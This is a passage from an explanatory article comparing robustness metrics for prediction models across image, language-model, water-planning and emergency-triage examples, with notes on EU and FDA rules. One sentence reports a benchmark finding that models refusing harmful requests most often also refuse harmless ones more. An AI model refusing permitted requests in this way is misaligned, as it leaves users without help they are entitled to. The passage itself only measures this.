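The averages cover datasets with very different results. Using overall accuracy to decide when to stop training lowered worst-group accuracy by 30.9 points on one set of chest X-rays but only 1.9 points on pictures of cats and dogs. So overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy can agree well on one dataset and badly on another, even though their formulas stay the same.

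The metrics conflict in a similar way in the self-driving study. On the dangerous scenes, Wayformer's best guess of the final position was off by 2.4 metres, compared with 3.3 metres for AutoBot. But Wayformer's predicted paths came too close to another road user in 6.6 percent of scenes, compared with 3.2 percent for AutoBot and 5.3 percent for the naive model. Navarro and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gains of large models don't bring proportionate gains on safety measures.

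### Rankings that change as the shift grows

A benchmark usually contains only one strength of each shift, and the best model at that strength may not be the best at another. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, added ten levels of random noise to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained small networks on clean and slightly noisy digits, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to help models handle new data. For each method, they selected the three networks out of 20 that did best at the fourth noise level. The table shows the selected networks' accuracy at that level and the next two.

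| Training method | Noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| VREx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% |
| Ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |

Noise is measured by its standard deviation, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. At the lowest of the three levels, CAD and Mixup are practically tied, since they differ by no more than the variation between networks. At the highest level, Mixup leads by more than 10 points. The table shows a large difference that a test at the lowest level could not detect, more than it shows a reversal.

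Rotated digits produced a clearer reversal. Models that started from CLIP or ImageNet training did slightly worse than models trained from scratch when the rotation was mild or moderate, but much better when it was strong. The two groups' curves cross as those of models A and B did earlier, with rotation in place of the share of younger children.

The study also tested whether robustness to a strong shift implies robustness to a mild one. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits did well on the noise levels in between. The same approach failed for rotation, where training on the most strongly rotated digits could make networks worse at the mildest rotations. On photographs altered to look poorly lit, training on the darkest images lowered accuracy on the clean ones.

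A worst-case search covers a range of shift strengths at once, because a shift set of a given size contains all the smaller shifts of the same kind. A model with a low worst-case loss at a large size must therefore also have a low loss at the smaller ones. A benchmark at one strength tests only that strength, so a developer would have to test at several strengths and report the worst result to get the same assurance.

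### Language models and changes of wording

Researchers often test a language model's robustness by changing the prompt without changing its meaning. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of robustness mostly follows from being good at the task. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with each question in 24 variations that combined paraphrases, different numbers of worked examples, added noise and two randomness settings. Their robustness score is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer in all 24 variations. Average accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variance in this score across models and datasets.

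High accuracy alone doesn't explain the pattern. The models were right about 95 to 97 percent of the time when judging whether film reviews were positive. If their errors had been random, they would have given the same answer in all 24 variations for only 33 to 54 percent of the reviews, but they did so for 81 to 94 percent. Models therefore tend to fail on the same few questions regardless of wording.

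However, most of the 92.4 percent probably comes from differences between datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 97 percent on the film reviews to 45 percent on graduate-level science questions, and consistency fell along with it. A developer can use this to see which tasks are safe, but choosing a model requires a comparison within one task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both right about 94 percent of the time, but the larger model was consistent on 78 percent of the questions and the smaller one on 56 percent.

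These figures set limits on worst-prompt accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right in every variation. A question that a model answers consistently is either always right or always wrong, and the always-wrong share cannot exceed the average error rate of about 6 percent. Worst-prompt accuracy is therefore between 72 and 78 percent for the larger model and between 50 and 56 percent for the smaller one. The two models have essentially the same average-prompt accuracy, but their worst-prompt accuracy differs by at least 16 points.

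The researchers also use scores from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, where the correlation between performance and robustness was 0.91 across datasets. Their paper lists the scores of 14 models on two of these datasets, so the same correlation can be calculated across models. It is 0.98 on an easy dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables and −0.11 on FinQA, a hard dataset about finance. Most of the difference comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored only 4 percent on FinQA but had the highest robustness score, 0.63. ToRR bases robustness on how little a model's results vary, so a model that is consistently wrong can score high. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation on FinQA is 0.61.

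Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tried two further robustness scores, the spread of a model's results across variations and the average drop from the original prompt. They report that both "correlate well" with the first score. The agreement they describe is mainly in how the scores rank datasets, so it is unclear whether the scores also rank models the same way. They suggest that researchers could focus less on measuring robustness, but the BoolQ result indicates that measuring it is still useful for choosing between two models that have both mastered a task. Their experiments also excluded closed models, strong attacks and models that use tools, so the claim may not hold for AI agents.

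A broader study of AI benchmarks gives another reason for caution. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models alike, which social scientists call convergent validity. They sorted the benchmarks into 11 concepts, such as reasoning, bias and refusal. Robustness is not one of them, and they counted tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) as tests of refusal.

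Rankings agreed fairly well among tests of the same capability but often weakly among tests of the same safety concept, including refusal. The format of the test mattered more than the concept. In a regression that predicted how well two benchmarks agreed, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When the regression distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all others, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. Whether two robustness benchmarks agree might therefore depend on whether they share a format, such as multiple-choice questions.

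The models that refused harmful requests most often also tended to refuse harmless ones. This resembles the conflict between worst-group accuracy and precision, since a model that refuses more requests will refuse more of both kinds. Desai and colleagues left BoolQ and the film reviews out of their main analysis because the leading models scored too similarly on them, but consistency scores still differed widely between models on both datasets.

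### Do worst-case losses predict observed ones?

A worst-case loss is useful as an upper limit. If the observed shift lies in the shift set, the observed loss cannot exceed the true worst-case loss. This limit may not predict how models rank, however, since the model with the lower limit may still have the higher loss under a particular shift.

The large image studies give little reason to expect such predictions from a general search. Attack scores added almost nothing to the predictions from ordinary accuracy. A search that reweights an error rate cannot add anything, because it ranks models in the same order as the error rate. For the worst-fraction average, Yang and colleagues offer indirect evidence from training. Over their 12 datasets, models trained to minimize this average had a mean worst-group accuracy of 57.8 percent, against 59.9 percent with ordinary training. Worst-fraction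 training raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1 to 75.5 percent on Waterbirds but lowered it from 66.4 to 48.2 percent on a dataset of sentence pairs. The highest-loss cases are probably often mislabelled or ambiguous, and they needn't belong to the worst-performing group.

Two smaller cases are encouraging. The sepsis estimate roughly matched the result at the second hospital, and in Li, Namkoong and Xia's satellite comparison, the model that did better on the worst subpopulations also did better later. In both cases, the search could change only a few named attributes, and at least one of them (test ordering in the hospitals, the year in the satellite images) really did change. That may be why these searches worked and attacks on photographs did not, but one pair of hospitals and one pair of models are too little evidence to establish it.

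Results from photographs may also not carry over to records about people. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after the shift, so a model that recognizes dogs well has a good chance of recognizing them elsewhere. But in hospital or census data, people with identical records may have different chances of illness or unemployment in different places. Ordinary accuracy at one hospital can then be a weak predictor of accuracy at another, and a worst-case search that holds those chances fixed will miss the change.

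## Reading a disagreement and choosing a metric before deployment

Few experiments check worst-case metrics against real shifts, so a developer whose metrics disagree usually has to find the reason in the original data. Sometimes the metrics disagree because the two shifts differ in size, the test set is too small, or one search stopped too early. It makes sense to rule these out first, because they are easy to check and have little to do with the model.

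### Size, noise and unfinished searches

Two metrics can be compared only if their shifts are about equally severe, so the developer should first match them on worst-case loss and then check whether the worst-case shifts still differ.

The gap also has to exceed the sampling error. For a worst-fraction average estimated from n patients, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[(\ell-\eta)^2 \mid \text{worst } \alpha]}{\alpha} - \big(\mathbb{E}[\ell-\eta \mid \text{worst } \alpha]\big)^2\right)$$

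where α is the fraction and η the cut-off above which patients belong to it. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the variance as growing with 1/α². Their formula does contain that factor, but only a share α of the patients contributes to it, so for a loss with a fixed maximum the growth is closer to 1/α. In effect, the test has only as many patients as the worst fraction contains.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients and a search over groups selects the worst 5 percent, which is 50 people. If the model misdiagnoses 20 of them, the worst-case error is 40 percent with a standard error of about 7 points. An overall error rate of 10 percent on all 1,000 patients has a standard error of about 1 point. A difference of 8 points between two models in their worst 5 percent is therefore weak evidence that one is better. To compare the models directly, the developer can resample the patients a few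 hundred times, repeat both searches each time and count how often their ranking reverses.

Noise also biases the result, because a search for the worst shift tends to select patients on whom the model does badly by chance. This probably made the weighting search of Thams and colleagues too pessimistic. Finding the shift on one half of the data and measuring its harm on the other half removes most of this bias.

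Search errors are easy to overlook. In the same experiment with pictures of faces, the weighting search also missed a more harmful shift that the quadratic search found. A developer can check for such errors by starting each search from the other's answer, as long as that answer is among the shifts the search allows. If the loss there is higher than at the search's own answer, the search had not found its worst case.

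### Several worst cases of nearly equal harm

Two metrics can find completely different shifts even when the model's loss is nearly the same on both. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 30 percent of patients with chest pain, 29 percent of patients with abdominal pain and 10 percent of everyone else, and each pain group makes up a fifth of the data. A search for the worst fifth by complaint selects chest pain, but a slightly different loss or a new sample may lead it to select abdominal pain. With 200 test patients in each group, chance would reverse their order about 40 percent of the time.

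The worst-case loss is much more stable than the worst-case shift. For two losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ over the same shift set,

$$\Big|\sup_{Q}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_1] - \sup_{Q}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_2]\Big| \le \max |\ell_1 - \ell_2|$$

so if the losses never differ by more than 0.02 on any patient, neither do the worst cases. No such limit holds for the shifts, which can jump from one group of patients to another after a tiny change in the loss.

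A near-tie shows up in the cross-evaluation matrix because each metric is almost as high under the other's shift as under its own. A developer can also look for near-ties directly by finding the worst-case shift, then searching for the shift most different from it that still causes, say, 95 percent of the rise in loss. If there is one, the model has two weaknesses, and the developer should report both because choosing between the metrics would hide one.

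### Which choice causes the gap

If the metrics still disagree after these checks, the developer can turn one into the other by changing the loss, the type of shift, the variables and the size of the shift one at a time. This works best when done in both directions, starting once from each metric, because two choices can together cause a disagreement that neither causes alone.

For example, model A from the first section misdiagnosed 5 percent of older children and 30 percent of younger ones, while model B misdiagnosed 10 percent of older children and 20 percent of younger ones. The table gives their worst-case errors under a chi-squared shift, using the (w − 1)² form of the divergence.

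| What may shift | Radius | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.0625 | 17.5% | 20.1% | A |
| Everything | 0.25 | 25.0% | 28.2% | A |
| Age only | 0.0625 | 12.5% | 13.0% | A |
| Age only | 0.25 | 15.0% | 14.0% | B |

The ranking reverses between the first row and the last. Neither a larger radius nor a restriction to age reverses it alone, but the two together do. The disagreement therefore means that model B is better if the age mix may change a lot.

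Each of the four choices points to a different property of the model and leaves a different fact to find out.

| Choice behind the gap | Likely property of the model | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | It makes different kinds of mistake on different patients, or many of its mistakes leave the decision unchanged | Which mistakes cost the most |
| Kind of change | Many patients lie close to the decision boundary | Whether the next site measures things differently |
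| Variables | Its errors are concentrated in certain groups, or they have little in common | Which attributes and practices differ between sites |
| Size | It does well under mild shifts and badly under severe ones, or the reverse | How much those attributes have changed before |

### When agreement is weak reassurance

Agreement between metrics is informative only if they could have disagreed. Searches that reweight the data to maximize the error rate always rank models in the same order as the unweighted error rate, apart from ties, so agreement between KL, chi-squared and worst-fraction searches counts as one result. Metrics with different losses can still miss the same shifts if they search the same shift set. For example, if they all reweight the original records, none of them can show how a model will perform on data from a new scanner.

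A developer can test whether the metrics all miss the same weakness by copying the model, corrupting the copy's predictions for some group, such as patients over 80 with no recorded blood pressure, and recalculating every metric. If a metric hardly changes, it is not evidence that the real model performs well on such patients, even if it agrees closely with the other metrics.

### What water planners found

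Planners of reservoirs and flood defences have studied this problem for longer than most machine-learning researchers. They compare plans across many possible futures, such as climate projections, without knowing how likely each one is, and they have many ways to summarize a plan's results in one number. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) applied several methods to the urban water supply of the Research Triangle in North Carolina and found that they produced substantially different plans.

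The clearest comparison is by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics* (2018). They break every metric into three steps. It first converts a plan's performance into a usable quantity, for example its regret, which is the shortfall from the best plan for that future. It then selects futures, such as only the worst one. Finally it combines the selected values, for example by taking their mean or variance. McPhail and colleagues compared ten metrics on three cases:

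- 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply under 125 futures,
- 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy under 28 futures, and
- 11 flood-protection strategies for a hypothetical Dutch river, the Waas, under 3,000 futures.

For each pair of metrics, they calculated the percentage of pairs of plans that both metrics ranked in the same order. 0 percent means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Pair of metrics | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
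|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean; mean with variance | 100% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Mean; worst future | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Largest regret; downside spread | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |
| Mean; peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

Downside spread, also called undesirable deviations, adds up how far a plan's results fall below their median in the worse half of futures. Peakedness describes the shape of the distribution of results.

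McPhail and colleagues conclude that the last step in calculating a metric, how it combines the values, matters most. Metrics that take a single value, a sum or a mean usually agreed with one another, while those based on skewness or peakedness agreed with few others. For prediction models, this is a reason to be wary of scores that measure only spread or only the drop in performance. The finding doesn't show that the combining step matters more than the choice of shifts, because every metric within a case used the same futures.

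They also state that if one policy beats another in every future, all metrics rank the two the same way. That is true of metrics based on means and worst cases, but not of those based on spread. A policy that always meets 60 percent of irrigation demand has no downside spread, while one that meets between 70 and 90 percent has some, even though it is better in every future. This may partly explain why agreement on irrigation was only 6 percent, though McPhail and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the uneven effects of reduced snowmelt on different policies.

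The 41 percent in Adelaide has a different cause. Many plans had a reliability of zero in their worst future, so the worst-case metric ranked them equally. A worst-fraction error rate also ties any two models that misdiagnose at least that fraction of patients. When a metric gives many candidates the same extreme score, the shift is too severe to help choose between them.

Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Is robustness really robust?*, add that preferences change. They simulated the operator of Lake Como, who must balance irrigation against flooding, and let the operator's caution change after runs of good or bad years. The system's performance varied considerably with the definition of robustness, and assuming the wrong level of caution generally made performance look worse than it was. They recommend treating the definition as another uncertain parameter. A hospital may likewise care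 more about missed patients after a bad winter than it did when it chose its metric.

It also matters whether a metric is used to choose among finished plans or to design them. *Solving the robustness puzzle* (Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on an Australian reservoir and Lake Como. The approach could make a large difference when the futures varied widely, but how much depended on the metric. The paper also describes an earlier study in which the choice of futures changed the robustness values a lot but the rankings only a little. How a metric is used may also matter for prediction models, where a developer who trains against a metric relies on it more than one who uses it to choose between two trained models.

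### Arguments over how to choose

Some researchers favour one general number, partly because vulnerable groups are difficult to list in advance. Li and colleagues add that a guarantee for every subpopulation above a given size is easy to explain to people outside the field. A developer can also set an acceptable loss and report the smallest subpopulation size for which the model stays within it. If the hospital accepts errors of up to 18 percent and only age may shift, model A is acceptable for every subpopulation that makes up at least 38 percent of patients, and model B for every one that makes up more than 25 percent.

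The usual reply is that the worst subpopulation may never occur. A less common one is that the number isn't really general, because it depends on which attributes Li and colleagues choose to define subpopulations.

Thams and colleagues prefer to name the plausible shifts. Doctors can judge whether a shift such as "20 points less testing for everyone" could happen, but they can't judge a radius that way. The list of shifts may be incomplete, and Thams and colleagues acknowledge that even testing against a complete list would measure only one kind of harm. For example, a model that infers a patient's race from a medical image may be objectionable even if no plausible shift makes it inaccurate.

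Ren and colleagues want the search for the worst-case shift to use the loss from the decision the model informs. A model may be more robust than its accuracy suggests if its errors don't change the decision, and less robust if small errors do. In one of their census examples, the worst-case shift for accuracy caused only 14 percent of the possible harm to the allocation.

The best counterargument comes from their own finding that small changes to the allocation problem can expose new worst cases. An evaluation tied to one decision may therefore no longer apply when the hospital opens a second ward or uses the score for something else. An error rate is less relevant to each use but remains meaningful for all of them.

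Others recommend a profile of several metrics. *How robust is a robust policy?* (2016) compared five metrics on policies for Europe's energy transition and found it very valuable to keep the average result separate from the spread around it. But a profile doesn't determine which model to deploy, and it gives a developer with a favourite model several chances to find a metric that supports it. Naming one main metric before seeing any results prevents most of this, and the others can then serve as checks.

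These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the metrics suit different stages. A general search takes little effort, and a low worst-case loss from it means the model does well across a very large set of shifts. If the worst-case loss is high, the developer needs named shifts to find out whether the danger is real, and the decision's loss to find out whether it matters. For the final choice between two models, named shifts with the decision's loss seem the best main metric, as long as the developer knows the decision and has some record of past changes.

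### Starting from the sensitivity

Gotoh and colleagues start from the losses instead. As in their shop example, the developer first finds the dangerous part of the loss distribution, then picks a shift set whose sensitivity depends on that part. The developer chooses the set's size last, by plotting average loss against sensitivity for a range of sizes to see how much each reduction in sensitivity raises the average loss.

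For the shop, a small chi-squared radius lowers the sensitivity from 211 to 190 and the average profit from 13.2 to 10.3. The paper reports the fall in sensitivity as 7.7 percent, but its figures give 10 percent. A much larger radius leads to the order of 44 items, with a sensitivity of 186 and a profit of 3.3. The first step reduces sensitivity by 21 and profit by 2.9, while the second reduces sensitivity by only 4 more and profit by another 7.0. Most shop owners would probably stop near the first step. Gotoh and colleagues say there is no correct size for the radius because it depends on the decision-maker.

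An evaluator with finished models has only a few points to plot, but the idea still helps. For example, the worst-case losses of models C and D cross at a chi-squared radius of about 0.02, and D is better below it. Choosing D therefore makes sense if the developer expects the coming shift to be smaller than that. Judging whether the shift will exceed 0.02 is easier than estimating its size.

When the plot shows that greater robustness would substantially reduce average performance, Gotoh and colleagues suggest changing the system. In their example, a shop pays its supplier for the right to return unsold items, which lowers the sensitivity of the 44-item order from 186 to 178 without reducing the average profit. In a hospital, having a nurse recheck the patients nearest the threshold might also lower sensitivity without reducing average performance.

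### Combining several metrics into one

A developer with several worst-case losses can take their maximum, their average or the largest regret. If all of them use the same loss, the maximum is itself a worst-case loss, over a shift set that contains all the separate ones:

$$\max_k \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{P}_k} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{P}_1 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{P}_K} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$$

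The average is the loss on a mixed population with equal parts of each worst case. It lets a good result under one shift make up for a bad result under another, so it is better suited to a model used in many hospitals than to a model used in one.

Regret here is the gap between a model's worst-case loss and the lowest worst-case loss among the candidates under the same metric. Using regret keeps a shift that hurts every model from dominating the result, but it makes the ranking depend on which models are candidates. Suppose three models have these worst-case error rates under a change in test ordering and under an older intake.

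| Model | Test ordering | Older intake | Maximum | Average | Largest regret, N and R only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 20% | 30% | 30% | 25% | 4 points | 12 points |
| R | 27% | 26% | 27% | 26.5% | 7 points | 8 points |
| S | 38% | 18% | 38% | 28% | – | 18 points |

The maximum favours R and the average favours N. Regret favours N when N and R are the only candidates, but it favours R once S is added, even though S is not the best choice under any of the three rules. A developer who uses regret should therefore fix the list of candidates in advance.

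Averaging metrics or taking their maximum doesn't work if they have different units. The average of a cross-entropy of 1.2 and an error rate of 0.15 is meaningless, and the maximum is the cross-entropy. Dividing each metric by its value on the original data removes the units but penalizes models that do well on that data, since an increase from 1 to 2 percent then looks worse than one from 20 to 30 percent. Ranks also have no units, but they ignore the size of the gaps between values.

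It is better to convert everything to the harm the decision causes, such as urgent patients missed per 1,000. Where that isn't possible, the developer can set a limit for each metric in its own units and require a model to meet them all. McPhail and colleagues recommend such pass-or-fail metrics when the planner faces a hard constraint, such as a city not running out of water. They recommend regret when the planner worries about spending too much on unneeded capacity.

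### Choosing a metric for a triage score

Suppose an emergency department has 20 fast-track slots for every 100 patients and must choose between two triage models. Respiratory patients make up 20 percent of arrivals, and 30 percent of them are urgent, compared with 10 percent of other patients. The table shows how many patients of each kind each model flags.

| Patients | Model T | Model U |
|---|---|---|
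| Urgent, respiratory | 90% | 70% |
| Urgent, other | 80% | 75% |
| Not urgent, respiratory | 30% | 5% |
| Not urgent, other | 5% | 5% |

The decision is who gets a slot. If a model flags more than 20 patients, the slots go to a random selection of them. The decision loss is the number of urgent patients per 100 arrivals who miss a slot that the best allocation would have given them.

The staff then choose which variables the search may change. They expect winter to change the share of respiratory patients and how many of those are urgent, so they include both. They keep test ordering fixed because nurses calculate the score before any doctor orders a test.

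The staff use past changes to decide how large a shift to consider. The highest respiratory shares in the last five winters were 26, 28, 31, 33 and 38 percent. If winters don't follow a trend, the next one has a one in six chance of exceeding all five, so the staff set the limit slightly above the highest share, at 40 percent. In the same records, between 25 and 35 percent of respiratory patients were urgent.

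The doctors then check whether the worst case for model T is plausible. Without the 40 percent limit, it is a department that sees only respiratory patients, which they reject at once. With the limit, it is a department where 40 percent of patients are respiratory and 35 percent of those are urgent. This department has 20 urgent patients for 20 slots, which the doctors recognize as a bad week in a flu season.

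Cross-evaluation compares this worst case with the one that a search by error rate finds for model T.

| Respiratory share | Urgent among them | Errors, T | Errors, U | Decision loss, T | Decision loss, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (original) | 30% | 10.0% | 8.1% | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 40% (worst for T's errors) | 25% | 13.9% | 8.7% | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 40% (worst for the decision) | 35% | 13.1% | 9.7% | 7.5 | 5.7 |

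The error-rate search selects a winter with fewer urgent patients, because model T makes most of its mistakes on respiratory patients who aren't urgent. That shift produces 56 percent of the possible rise in T's decision loss. Model U also has the lower error rate in every row, but T has the lower decision loss on ordinary days and U has the lower decision loss in a severe winter. If 30 percent of respiratory patients are urgent, the two models have equal decision loss when respiratory patients make up about 32 percent of arrivals, a share that two of the last five winters exceeded.

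The gap of 1.8 urgent patients in the last row is probably real. With 2,000 test patients, its standard error is about 0.7 if the two models' mistakes are independent.

Before choosing U, the hospital should consider adding slots. Model T loses urgent patients in winter mainly because it flags 28 people for 20 slots. With 23 slots, the two models are equal in the worst case, and with 28 slots T's loss falls to 2.6 while U's stays at 5.7. If the hospital can staff eight more slots during flu season, T is the better score all year.

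The written report can be short. It should give both models' decision losses on the original data and in the worst case, describe the worst case in terms of patients, and state that the limits come from five winters. It should also list what the search left out, such as a new device for measuring oxygen levels or a change in the number of slots.

### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The Act doesn't specify a robustness metric, a set of shifts or a shift size, and leaves measurement methods to technical standards and to benchmarks that the European Commission is to encourage. Article 13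 comes closer to requiring a worst-case evaluation, because the instructions for use must mention foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or robustness. A list of named shifts with their worst-case losses would fit that requirement well.

Draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2025, asks manufacturers for results by patient subgroup and recommends plans to monitor performance after release. It doesn't prescribe a worst-case metric. Subbaswamy and colleagues, whose work the FDA helped to fund, suggest that reviewers could use the worst subsample to write a "warning label" for a model. For their sepsis model, the label would warn hospitals where tests are ordered for nearly everyone.
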